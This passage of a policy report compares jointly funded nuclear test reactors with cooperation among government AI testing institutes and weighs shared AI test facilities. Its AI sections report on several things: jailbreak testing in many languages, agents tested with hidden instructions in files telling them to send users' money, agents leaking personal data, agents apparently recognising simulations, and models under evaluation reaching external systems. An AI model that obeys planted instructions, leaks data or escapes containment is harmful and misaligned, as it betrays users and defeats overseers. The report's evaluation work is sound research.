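NEA joint projects use plants that national bodies own, and a member of FIDES-II can leave with six months' notice. By contrast, a government that no longer wants to pay for the JRC's nuclear work would have to leave Euratom, as Britain did in 2020, or persuade the other members to cut the budget. Because governments can't easily stop paying, the free-rider problem among EU countries largely disappears, but countries without reactors have to pay too. Only 12 of the 27 EU members generate nuclear electricity, according to the European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025).

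### The JRC's safety experiments

The JRC ran a cooling loop called LOBI at Ispra from 1979 to 1991. It modelled a German 1,300-megawatt plant at about 1/700 of the volume and was much smaller than PKL or LSTF. But its heaters could produce 5.3 megawatts, the plant's full power at that scale, and it could run at full pressure. LOBI could therefore simulate the first seconds of a large pipe break, which PKL cannot.

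Staff at two other Ispra facilities, FARO and KROTOS, studied what happens when molten fuel falls into water. The melt can break into fine drops and boil the water so fast that the steam causes an explosion, which might damage the reactor vessel or the containment. In FARO, they poured up to about 175 kilograms of molten uranium and zirconium oxide into water. KROTOS tests used only a few kilograms, so staff could repeat a test with a different melt.

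In KROTOS, molten aluminium oxide, a common stand-in for reactor fuel, exploded violently, sometimes without any trigger. The mixture of uranium and zirconium oxides did not explode by itself, and released much less energy when staff triggered it with a small pressure pulse. Analysts who relied on the stand-in would therefore have overestimated the danger. A Korean facility called TROI later produced spontaneous explosions with a similar mixture, so the question remained open. By then KROTOS had moved to CEA's site at Cadarache, and SERENA, an NEA joint project, used both facilities to investigate the difference.

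The JRC's hot cells at Karlsruhe are mainly for examining used fuel and fuels that contain plutonium. The JRC also made the fuel samples for two experiments in its largest test facility, the High Flux Reactor (HFR) at Petten. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the experiments were meant to measure creep, the slow deformation of fuel under load. Staff pressed on a stack of small fuel discs inside the reactor, at average temperatures between 481 and 1,130°C, and recorded changes in the stack's length.

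Both experiments failed. The one with uranium oxide leaked during its first reactor cycle in 2020, and the one with mixed uranium-plutonium oxide leaked after four more cycles. An outside team could not establish the cause, but suspected the alloy that joined the parts and the way the manufacturer had ground the thin tubing. The Commission reported this openly, whereas IFE's staff at Halden hid faults from private customers.

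Another experiment at Petten, SAGA, tested several fluoride salts in which some designers want to dissolve reactor fuel. The salts would be molten in the reactor, but once they are solid and in storage, radiation can make them release fluorine, a toxic and corrosive gas. Staff sealed samples in capsules, placed them next to used HFR fuel in the storage pool and measured the pressure continuously. Salts of heavier elements absorbed more energy from the radiation and gave off more fluorine. In later tests, staff heated the capsules to find out how quickly the gas recombines with the salt. A second round of irradiation began in December 2023 to check the findings.

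### One reactor, several paymasters

The HFR has run since 1961 and produces 45 megawatts of heat. Euratom owns it, on a 99-year lease from the Dutch state. NRG, a Dutch nuclear company, operates it, sells its services and has held the operating licence since 2005. The Dutch nuclear regulator supervises it as it would any national reactor.

A supplementary programme, separate from the JRC's ordinary budget, pays for the reactor's operation. The Council approves a new programme every few years. Only interested states contribute, and the Netherlands pays almost everything.

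| € million | 2020–2023 | 2024–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, through NRG | 26.654 | 26.215 |
| France, through CEA | 1.200 | 0.600 |
| Total | 27.854 | 26.815 |

In return for its funding, France had the HFR irradiate samples of the aluminium alloys that CEA is using to build the Jules Horowitz Reactor. The samples spent 1,764 full-power days in the HFR's core, one of the longest irradiations in its history, and came out in December 2023. The end of this work may help explain why the French contribution then fell by half.

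Of the 2020–2023 budget, €5.7 million went to used fuel, €3.2 million to a decommissioning fund and €2.9 million to the JRC's staff, utilities and other support. The remaining €16 million or so, about €4 million a year, is far too little to run a reactor of this size, so most of the operating money must come from elsewhere, probably from customers who buy medical isotopes.

About 30,000 patients a day depend on these isotopes, according to the European Commission's *Operation of the High Flux Reactor in the period 2020-2023* (2025), though the staff document also gives 25,000. The Commission also states that the isotopes are used in more than 65 per cent of the 10 million diagnoses of this kind in Europe each year. Halden had no comparable source of income. The HFR ran for 991 days from 2020 to 2023, more than 90 per cent of the planned time, although leaks interrupted it in 2022 and 2023.

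Unlike IFE at Halden, Euratom does not cover its reactor's operating deficits, including any maintenance or repair costs. If a major part failed, NRG or the Dutch government would have to pay.

Euratom is responsible for dismantling the reactor. Independent experts appointed by the JRC put the cost at about €244 million, with a risk that it will be higher. The fund held €23.6 million at the end of 2023 and grows by €0.8 million a year, a rate at which closing the gap would take about 275 years. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the adoption of the 2024-2027 high flux reactor* (2025) fixes the contributions of the Netherlands and France even if decommissioning costs rise, so the common budget must cover any increase.

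This arrangement favours the Netherlands, because a Dutch company sells the isotopes while all EU members pay to remove the reactor. But patients across Europe benefit, and the Netherlands has paid for the reactor's upkeep when most other members would not.

### What happens when Pallas opens?

In 2023 the Dutch government decided to finance a new reactor at Petten, called Pallas, which will take over isotope production. Until then NRG plans to keep the HFR running and to expand its isotope output. If NRG notifies the regulator that it is shutting the HFR down for good, the Dutch and French contributions stop.

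The host country and the operator will therefore largely decide when the HFR closes, even though Euratom owns it. The Commission names Pallas as the successor for isotope production but names none for safety research. FIDES-II members are preparing new experiments at the HFR, including INCREASE-HFR, and would need another reactor for any follow-up after it closes.

The Commission and the Dutch state may also agree to transfer the job of dismantling the HFR to the Netherlands. The expert review of the costs was partly meant to prepare for such a decision.

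### Eurochemic and Dragon

Joint ownership was also an early ambition of the NEA's predecessor, the European Nuclear Energy Agency. In the late 1950s the agency helped set up two large joint undertakings, which had very different legal forms.

Eurochemic was an international company with public and private shareholders from 13 countries. It built a plant near Mol in Belgium to reprocess used fuel, which means dissolving it to recover uranium and plutonium. The plant ran from 1966 to 1974 and trained many specialists, but it was too small to make money. It also faced competition from France and Germany, two of the largest shareholder countries, which preferred to develop their own reprocessing industries.

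The shareholder countries paid for some of the early waste treatment, and the company was wound up by 1990. Belgium took over the site and most of the remaining work, which Belgian electricity consumers later helped fund through a levy. Demolition of the main building took until 2014.

The Dragon project built a helium-cooled reactor at Winfrith in England. It had an international staff and budget but was not a company and could not own anything. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority held the property and signed contracts on the project's behalf, much as a host does in a joint project today. The project ended in 1976, after Britain and Euratom, the two largest contributors, failed to agree on how to pay for another term.

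The Dragon reactor stayed with the British authority, and British taxpayers are paying to dismantle it. Joint ownership of a company therefore protected Belgium little better than the looser Dragon agreement protected Britain. In both cases, the partners' obligations ended long before the radioactive waste was dealt with.

| Facility | Owner | Main reason for closure | Who pays most of the remaining costs |
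|---|---|---|---|
| Eurochemic | International company | Competition from national plants | Belgium |
| Dragon | British authority, for the project | Dispute over funding | United Kingdom |
| Halden | Norwegian institute | Financial risk to the owner | Norway |
| HFR | Euratom | Still open, Pallas to replace it for isotopes | Euratom |

Euratom is the exception because it still exists. A government that wants other countries to share clean-up costs needs either a partner that will last for decades or a fund that is large enough from the start to cover them.

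### Is common funding steadier?

The JRC's nuclear budget was €426 million for 2021 to 2024, or about €107 million a year. EU Monitor reports that more than 63 per cent went on staff, 29 per cent on buildings and 8 per cent on scientific operations. Buildings therefore cost about €31 million a year and scientific operations about €8.5 million. NEA joint projects mostly leave staff and building costs to the host. The JRC can keep its laboratories and specialists between experiments, but it has comparatively little left for the experiments themselves.

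Its funding is also known further ahead. Governments had already set aside the €598 million for Euratom research in 2026 and 2027 when they agreed the EU's seven-year budget, according to the European Commission. But a common budget exposes every laboratory to the same cut. In 2021 the Council cut the research programme by 20 per cent, which hampered the JRC's work, according to the Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme* (2025). Euratom's scientific advisers also regret that its funding for fission research has fallen over several decades. Although the Commission and the advisers both want more money for the field, the cut itself is documented.

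The Commission has proposed €6.682 billion for 2028 to 2032, much of it for fusion, including ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France. Science Business' *Commission proposes a five-fold budget increase beyond 2028* puts the JRC's share at €760 million, or €152 million a year, about 43 per cent more than in 2021 to 2024 before adjusting for inflation. Fission research outside the JRC would get €590 million, up from €266 million in the last five-year programme. The Commission also wants outside researchers to have access to the JRC's nuclear laboratories.

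Governments have not agreed to these figures. In March 2026, a Council working group was due to discuss a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme* (2026). The final programme needs unanimous approval.

The need for unanimity has caused serious trouble before. From 1968 to 1972 governments could not agree on a new multi-year programme and kept the JRC going with one-year programmes. They later argued for about two years over where to build JET, a large fusion experiment. Ispra was a candidate, but they chose Culham in England in 1977.

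Disputes of this kind are less visible today, but decisions can still be slow. The Council adopted the supplementary programme for the HFR on 22 May 2025, almost 17 months after the programme began on 1 January 2024, according to EU Monitor's *COM(2025)111* (2025). The Council had to apply the decision retroactively. An operator without other income might not have been able to wait that long.

### Closed laboratories that everyone still pays for

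The Commission has run a programme to dismantle the JRC's old nuclear installations since 1999. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (2026) covers the next phase, and ministers reached a partial agreement on it in June 2026. A host country could volunteer to take over a site's decommissioning and waste, but Euratom would have to pay the full cost of dismantling and waste storage.

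The host would gain control of the work without paying for it, a much better position than Belgium's after Eurochemic. A country that expects such terms has less reason to fear being left with an old reactor, so it may be more willing to accept a shared facility.

The draft sets aside €966 million for 2028 to 2034, but ministers have not yet agreed on the amount. The money also has to cover nuclear safety work outside the EU. The HFR alone could use a quarter of it, although much of that spending would probably come after 2034. Countries that joined the EU decades after the JRC built its first laboratories will help pay to dismantle them, including countries that have never had a nuclear power plant.

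## What do government AI testing institutes already test together?

Euratom's members jointly own laboratories and must pay to dismantle them. Government institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) also cooperate across borders, but they mostly share methods, test questions and software. In their tests, called evaluations, the institutes give an AI model questions or tasks and judge its output. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others check for unwanted behaviour such as lying.

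The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK became coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

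The British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their names. The UK's is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

### What can members require of AI developers?

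The Network has no authority over developers, and most of its members can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. The EU is the clearest exception, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. The British government seemed to be moving away from compulsory access as early as 2024, according to *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024).

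American companies also cooperate voluntarily. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a White House document promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have no uniform rules and are in a weak position relative to the companies they assess.

Members also join for different reasons. CAISI's task is to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British government talks more about public trust and AI adoption.

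Funding is also uneven. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024. Australia drew on outside researchers for the joint exercises, including its national science agency and several private groups, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

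### One model, three scores

For the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They chose easy benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) because they wanted to compare methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the scores in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

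| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall R, the share of the right answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When the mathematics scores differed, the teams exchanged code and read each other's logs. They found that their software extracted answers differently and limited the model's reasoning to different lengths. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by more than six points. An institute working alone would probably have had no reason to suspect its first result.

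The reading scores differed because the teams deliberately instructed the model in different ways. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave basic instructions. None of the three scores is wrong, but they measure different things about the model. Nuclear analysts call this problem the user effect.

The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples the team gave it were all in English. Members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

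### Are safeguards weaker in other languages?

The second exercise followed this advice. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it and published the first results in February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The other institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations, then judged the answers in their own languages. Australia and Japan repeated some tests on different computer systems.

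The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, but the results for every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay and some other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

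A third model also graded the answers. It was useful for a first assessment, but people still had to check subtle cases. The human grades had weaknesses too, because most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are systems built around a language model that plan a task and carry it out in several steps, using software tools such as email. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity. The reports on the second and third exercises do not list the American institute among the participants.

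In Singapore's strand, two unnamed models acted as agents. Model A was large and closed, while Model B was smaller and open-weight. Both received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The tools were simulated, so neither agent could send real money or data.

Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

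Averaged over all languages, Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and Model B about 23 per cent. The table shows four of the languages.

| Language | Model A passed (%) | Model B passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |

The differences between languages are less certain than they look. For two independent samples of n tasks with a pass rate p, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is

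1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 156 and p near 0.5, this margin is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than Model A's gap between English and Farsi. The margin may be somewhat smaller because the tasks were the same in each language, but each model ran only once per language, and translation errors added uncertainty. The 33-point gap between the two models in English is far too large to be chance.

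Agents also failed if they refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if they could not operate the tools, so a low pass rate does not always mean that an agent was dangerous. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Model B's pass rate on tasks about sensitive information was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thought this was because the model had difficulty following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. If the team is right, a regulator who relied on the pass rate alone would mistake a lack of skill for safety, and the next model may have that skill.

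Two other models graded the agents, and they disagreed with the human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. They were usually too lenient. In one case, one of these models noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". A few agents also seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what they would do in real use.

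### Do test settings change the result?

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on puzzles in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find hidden text. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. With standard settings, Model E succeeded in about 68 per cent of attempts on an easier set called Intercode and 11 per cent on a professional-level set called Cybench. The figures for Model F were 57 and 8 per cent.

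The teams then changed one setting at a time. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and tokens are the words or parts of words it processes.

| Setting | Variations | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 or 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Instructions | Two alternatives | No significant effect |
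| Tools | One programming tool removed | Slight drop, as agents found ways around it |

At the highest temperature, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode as at the lowest, but its average score was 39 per cent lower. The closing summary by Seah and colleagues and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both name Model F as the model sensitive to temperature. The detailed results consistently point to Model E, so someone probably swapped the labels.

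Each model attempted every puzzle ten times, although the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts. On roughly half of the Intercode puzzles, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. This variation is another reason to be cautious about the results on fraud and leaks, which come from single runs.

Reviewers also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as a missing file or no internet connection, in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. One puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four failures. The agents could still have solved most of these puzzles another way, but the scores may underestimate their abilities. When a government wants to know whether a model can help hackers, underestimating its abilities is a more serious error than overestimating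 them.

### Singapore and South Korea continue with agents

Two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, have since followed up on the leaks with a joint test (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). They gave three agents 12 routine office and customer service tasks, with no attacker involved. None of the agents completed all of the tasks correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but looked up more personal data than they needed or sent personal data to the wrong person.

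The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and then built their test environments separately to see whether the environment affected the findings. They also fixed a weakness of the 2025 exercise by scoring correctness and safety separately. If an agent never reached the step where it could leak data, they recorded the risk as untested instead of counting the result as safe.

### What the members agree on

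UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions that the Network published in February 2026. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should define their purpose in advance, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. The open questions included how much to publish about dangerous capabilities and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

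A more detailed guide followed at a meeting in Seoul in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises independent evaluators who run existing tests to check automatic grading against a sample of human judgements and to consider whether a model has already seen the test questions in training. It builds on a draft by the American standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body.

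The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, or the interpretation of results. It also leaves out most issues specific to agents, the subject of the members' latest joint tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next guidance. The members have therefore agreed first on the simplest tests, though governments probably worry more about the others.

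### What is shared and what stays national

Members share software freely. The UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are toolkits that run tests, record the results and come with many public benchmarks. The cybersecurity teams used Inspect along with HiBayES, a British statistical program, and an American version of Cybench. Singapore put the translated prompts from the second exercise on Moonshot's public site.

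The institutes have announced no common budget. At the launch in 2024 they presented more than $11 million, but only for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They also have no shared computing centre. In each exercise, a few institutes ran the models and the others mainly contributed translations, grading and analysis. The cybersecurity teams had time to try only a few settings.

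Public tests are easy to share but lose value once developers train models on them. Secret tests avoid this problem, but the known examples are national. In July 2026 NIST launched a closed test environment with data that model developers cannot see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. CAISI has also worked with the company Scale AI on 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes, and Scale keeps the data private. Canada's institute generally favours openness but would withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking.

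The Network also has no standing right to test models before their release. The American and British institutes jointly tested a model from the developer Anthropic in 2024, but their arrangement gave the other eight members no access.

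## Could AI testing institutes share facilities as nuclear regulators do?

Sharing a facility would be harder for the Network's members to arrange than exchanging software and methods. They would have to agree on where to locate it, who may use it and who pays for it when it is idle. Nuclear regulators share test reactors despite these difficulties because the reactors are costly, scarce and reusable. An AI facility is worth pooling only if it has similar qualities.

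### What could they pool?

The table gives a rough judgement of five kinds of facility.

| Facility | Costly? | Scarce? | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing capacity | Yes | Mainly at busy times | Yes, for a few years |
| Isolated sites for hazardous cyber tests | Yes, especially the staff | Yes | Yes, with regular updates |
| Secure rooms for model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratories for biology studies | Yes | Less so | The rooms are, the results much less |
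| Private test sets | Moderately | Yes | For about a year |

Institutes can rent computing capacity from several companies, so it is less scarce than a test reactor. Sharing reserved machines would also save less than it seems to, because institutes all want to test a leading model when it comes out and would need the machines in the same weeks. Ten institutes would therefore find it hard to take turns, even if each ran large tests for only four weeks a year and left its machines idle for the other 48. They would save more by running an expensive test once and giving everyone the results.

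Isolated sites for hacking tests, where a model attacks copies of real computer networks, are a better candidate for sharing. Members can copy the software, but few people know how to build realistic targets and keep a capable model from reaching real networks. Their skills carry over from one model to the next.

Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Testers can use them to study what happens inside the model, or to retrain it and see whether they can remove its safeguards. A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model, so the room that holds them must be very secure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes secure evaluation infrastructure among its topics. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres with separate compartments and one-way data links that could protect weights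 from the most capable states.

According to RAND, builders could start on the centres now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their few outside connections, fixed software and restricted entry would be awkward for testers who need to change their tools often.

In biology studies, researchers compare how well people do laboratory work with and without a model's help. Universities and government agencies already have suitable laboratories. Much of the money goes to recruiting and supervising participants, and the result applies to the model they used. Institutes would therefore do better to share the cost of a study than to build a laboratory.

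Private test sets are scarce because experts have to write hard questions that no model has met in training. But each new holder could leak them. If every holder has a probability p of leaking the set within a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that N holders keep it secret is

(1 − p)^N

If each institute that holds a copy of the test questions has a 5 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the questions have a 95 per cent chance of staying secret for the year when one institute holds them, but only about a 60 per cent chance when ten do. The 5 per cent is an assumption, but at any level of leak risk, each extra copy lowers the chance that the questions stay secret.

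Members could avoid most of this risk by keeping the questions at one site and running every test there. Developers would have to install their models at the site too, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record the questions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites early trials of secure test environments that keep the test data private.

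### Who has proposed a joint AI laboratory?

The Atlantic Council saw the statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul as groundwork for institutes to share expertise, datasets and infrastructure. Many published proposals go further and would create a new institution, often modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that governments fund jointly.

The label "CERN for AI" covers very different plans. According to a reply in the online discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, the Simon Institute, a think tank, found 14 proposals and three existing projects that used it. The plans include a public rival to commercial developers, an institute that tests models, more computing power for Europe, and joint development of leading models. The commenter used an AI model to write the reply, so the count needs checking, but the proposals below differ just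 as widely.

Several proposals are for shared research facilities. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a multilateral institute with its own laboratory at an established academic institution. Chatham House discusses an international body for AI safety research on the scale of CERN, which would need privileged access to companies' models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries collaborating on AI safety might need a shared computing cluster, because some of this research requires very large models. Members would save money through economies of scale, and might trust the results more if they had built the machines together.

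Other authors want governments to develop advanced AI together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the two countries should jointly back the world's best AI laboratory instead of racing each other. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would sort AI by risk. Under it, developers could build very high-risk systems only inside an international joint laboratory, and nobody could build extremely risky ones until adequate safety measures existed. PYMNTS describes a paper by Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy on how such a laboratory might be designed.

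These plans are much too large for the testing institutes. CFG's *EU needs a CERN moment* estimates that a world-class European developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, which is more than 2,000 times the yearly common fund of FIDES-II. A test facility does not have to train a leading model, so this estimate is of little use for working out what the institutes would need.

The NEA's joint projects are a closer precedent for shared AI testing than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is the main nuclear precedent in these debates. The IAEA's safeguards check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but do not test whether a reactor is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that AI testing institutes could specialise, for instance with one studying the inner workings of models and another the biological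 skills that people might gain from them, and that their cooperation would prepare the way for an international inspection system like the IAEA's safeguards.

Companies could also share facilities without governments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers pool computing power for safety work, which would make testing faster and help smaller companies. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, describes in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* how developers could test a model once and share the results with several government institutes. This arrangement would spare developers repeated tests, though Scale AI has a commercial interest in it.

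### What do the critics say?

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, backs a CERN for AI but concedes that the idea lacks a detailed plan that would work and fit the interests of companies and governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly complains that authors often list comparisons with other fields but seldom examine them in detail.

CERN's success may also be a poor guide to what a new body would achieve. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the ITER fusion project is nine years behind schedule and that private companies could overtake it. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* says such a body's research structure "cannot be a copy-paste". It draws instead on the American ARPA agencies, which fund outside teams for limited periods.

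The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a proposal for an international AI safety project, raises two other problems. The project might not get access to the models it would study, and it might draw safety researchers away from the leading developers. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* warns that cooperation takes up members' staff time and capacity, and possibly money, and recommends clear goals and deadlines.

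Some advocates think the commitments on offer are too weak. A viewpoint in Science Business criticises the European Commission's AI plans for falling short of the binding treaty behind CERN. A treaty would give a laboratory steadier support, but the FIDES-II agreement needed only two signatures to take effect. Testing institutes with small budgets and uncertain mandates could join a similar agreement much sooner than a treaty.

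### Results that go out of date

Analysts still use measurements made in 1988 at LSTF, the Japanese test loop. By contrast, some hard AI benchmarks have lasted little more than a year before the best models solved nearly all the problems, leaving the benchmarks unable to show which model was the most capable.

The short useful life of an AI test set gives institutes a stronger reason to split its cost. If a fuel experiment costs €1 million and stays useful for 30 years, it costs about €33,000 per year of use, compared with €1 million for a test set that costs the same but lasts one year.

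Free riding would be less attractive in AI testing than in nuclear safety because AI test results go out of date faster. A government that waits three years for fuel data can still use them, but an AI developer would have replaced the tested model many times by then. Members would therefore benefit from early access even if the results stayed confidential for only a few weeks. Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their test results matter for longer because people can keep using their copies for years, and nobody can recall them.

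Old results also show how quickly AI abilities have grown, if testers keep the exact questions, settings and logs. Planning early to keep these records is even more urgent than it is for nuclear data, because test software and models change so fast.

Nuclear approval procedures would be too slow for AI testing. For the second term of FIDES-II, members discussed proposals in October 2023 and approved the work in March and June 2024. Many of the experiments take years. AI developers replace their leading models within weeks or months, so if a board took five to eight months to approve a test, the model it had chosen would often be out of date by then. The board would have to approve the funding and methods in advance and let the testers choose the model.

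AI tests are much easier to repeat than fuel tests. The Halden team ran out of very high burn-up fuel after four tests, but copies of an AI model are identical and testing does not use them up. Several institutes can run the same test at once in different countries, as the Network's members have done. They need a common site only when the model, the questions or the test itself is too sensitive to distribute.

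### Who lets the testers in?

A power plant cannot load a new fuel until the regulator accepts it, so fuel suppliers have a reason to provide samples for testing. Most AI developers can release a model without any government's approval and can refuse a test with little immediate consequence. They would also give away much more than a fuel supplier does if they shared a model's weights, because a competitor who obtained the weights could run the model, while one who obtained a fuel rod would still have to work out how to manufacture it.

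Developers do cooperate when they have less to lose. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. This is weak evidence that either would send an unreleased model to a laboratory run by ten governments. They might agree to use a shared facility if its results replaced several national tests. Governments would then have to accept each other's results, which is difficult when some want evidence for regulation and others mainly want to help their industry.

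A government may also regard a leading model as a strategic asset and stop the developer from sending it abroad. Bucknall and colleagues examine this problem for rivals such as the United States and China. They identify four risks:

- The joint work could speed up the development of dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets about other technologies, such as the computer networks that run a country's infrastructure.
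- A participant could do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a way into shared software.

They judge that rivals would find it harder to share infrastructure and evaluations than to agree on protocols or develop ways to verify claims about AI systems. Computing power can serve harmful projects as well as safety research. Testers also use techniques that bring out a model's best performance, which a rival could use to improve its own models.

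Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against sharing facilities, though. If members used a common cluster, they might notice sooner when one of them started a dangerous project. Most of the Network's members are allies, so the risks between them are smaller. A country with a leading developer could still prefer to test with one or two trusted partners, as the United States and the United Kingdom have done.

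### When models get out of the test

In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under evaluation had reached external computer systems. Some of these cases involved the same contractor. The incidents suggest that containing a capable model is a specialised job that developers and institutes may struggle to do well alone. A shared site could employ a permanent security team, keep its networks physically separate and let inspectors from several countries check them.

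The common contractor also shows that when many organisations depend on one site, a single mistake can affect all their tests. Suppose each of ten separate sites has a 10 per cent chance of an unnoticed gap in its defences. On average one of the ten has a gap, and the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If the institutes moved to a common site that was no better protected, the average number of exposed tests would be the same, but there would be a 10 per cent chance that all the tests were exposed at once. A common site is therefore safer only if members use the money they save to protect it better.

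A second site with different software and staff would help members find faults. Singapore and South Korea similarly built separate environments for their joint test of data leaks. However, a second site would reduce the savings from sharing. A cheaper precaution is to publish the security software and reward outsiders who find mistakes in it, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for jointly developed verification tools.

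Members could also share containment methods without sharing models. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

The site's defences would need constant upgrading, because a barrier that contains this year's models may not contain next year's. If a model attacked a hospital abroad from the shared site, the host institute might also have to face the legal claims alone under terms like those of FIDES-II, much as IFE carried the financial risk at Halden.

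### An illustrative agreement

The following design is illustrative, and its amounts are invented. Ten institutes together pay €5 million a year into a common fund, slightly more than FIDES-II members do. One government provides a guarded building for hacking tests and work with model weights.

| Use of the common fund | € million a year |
|---|---|
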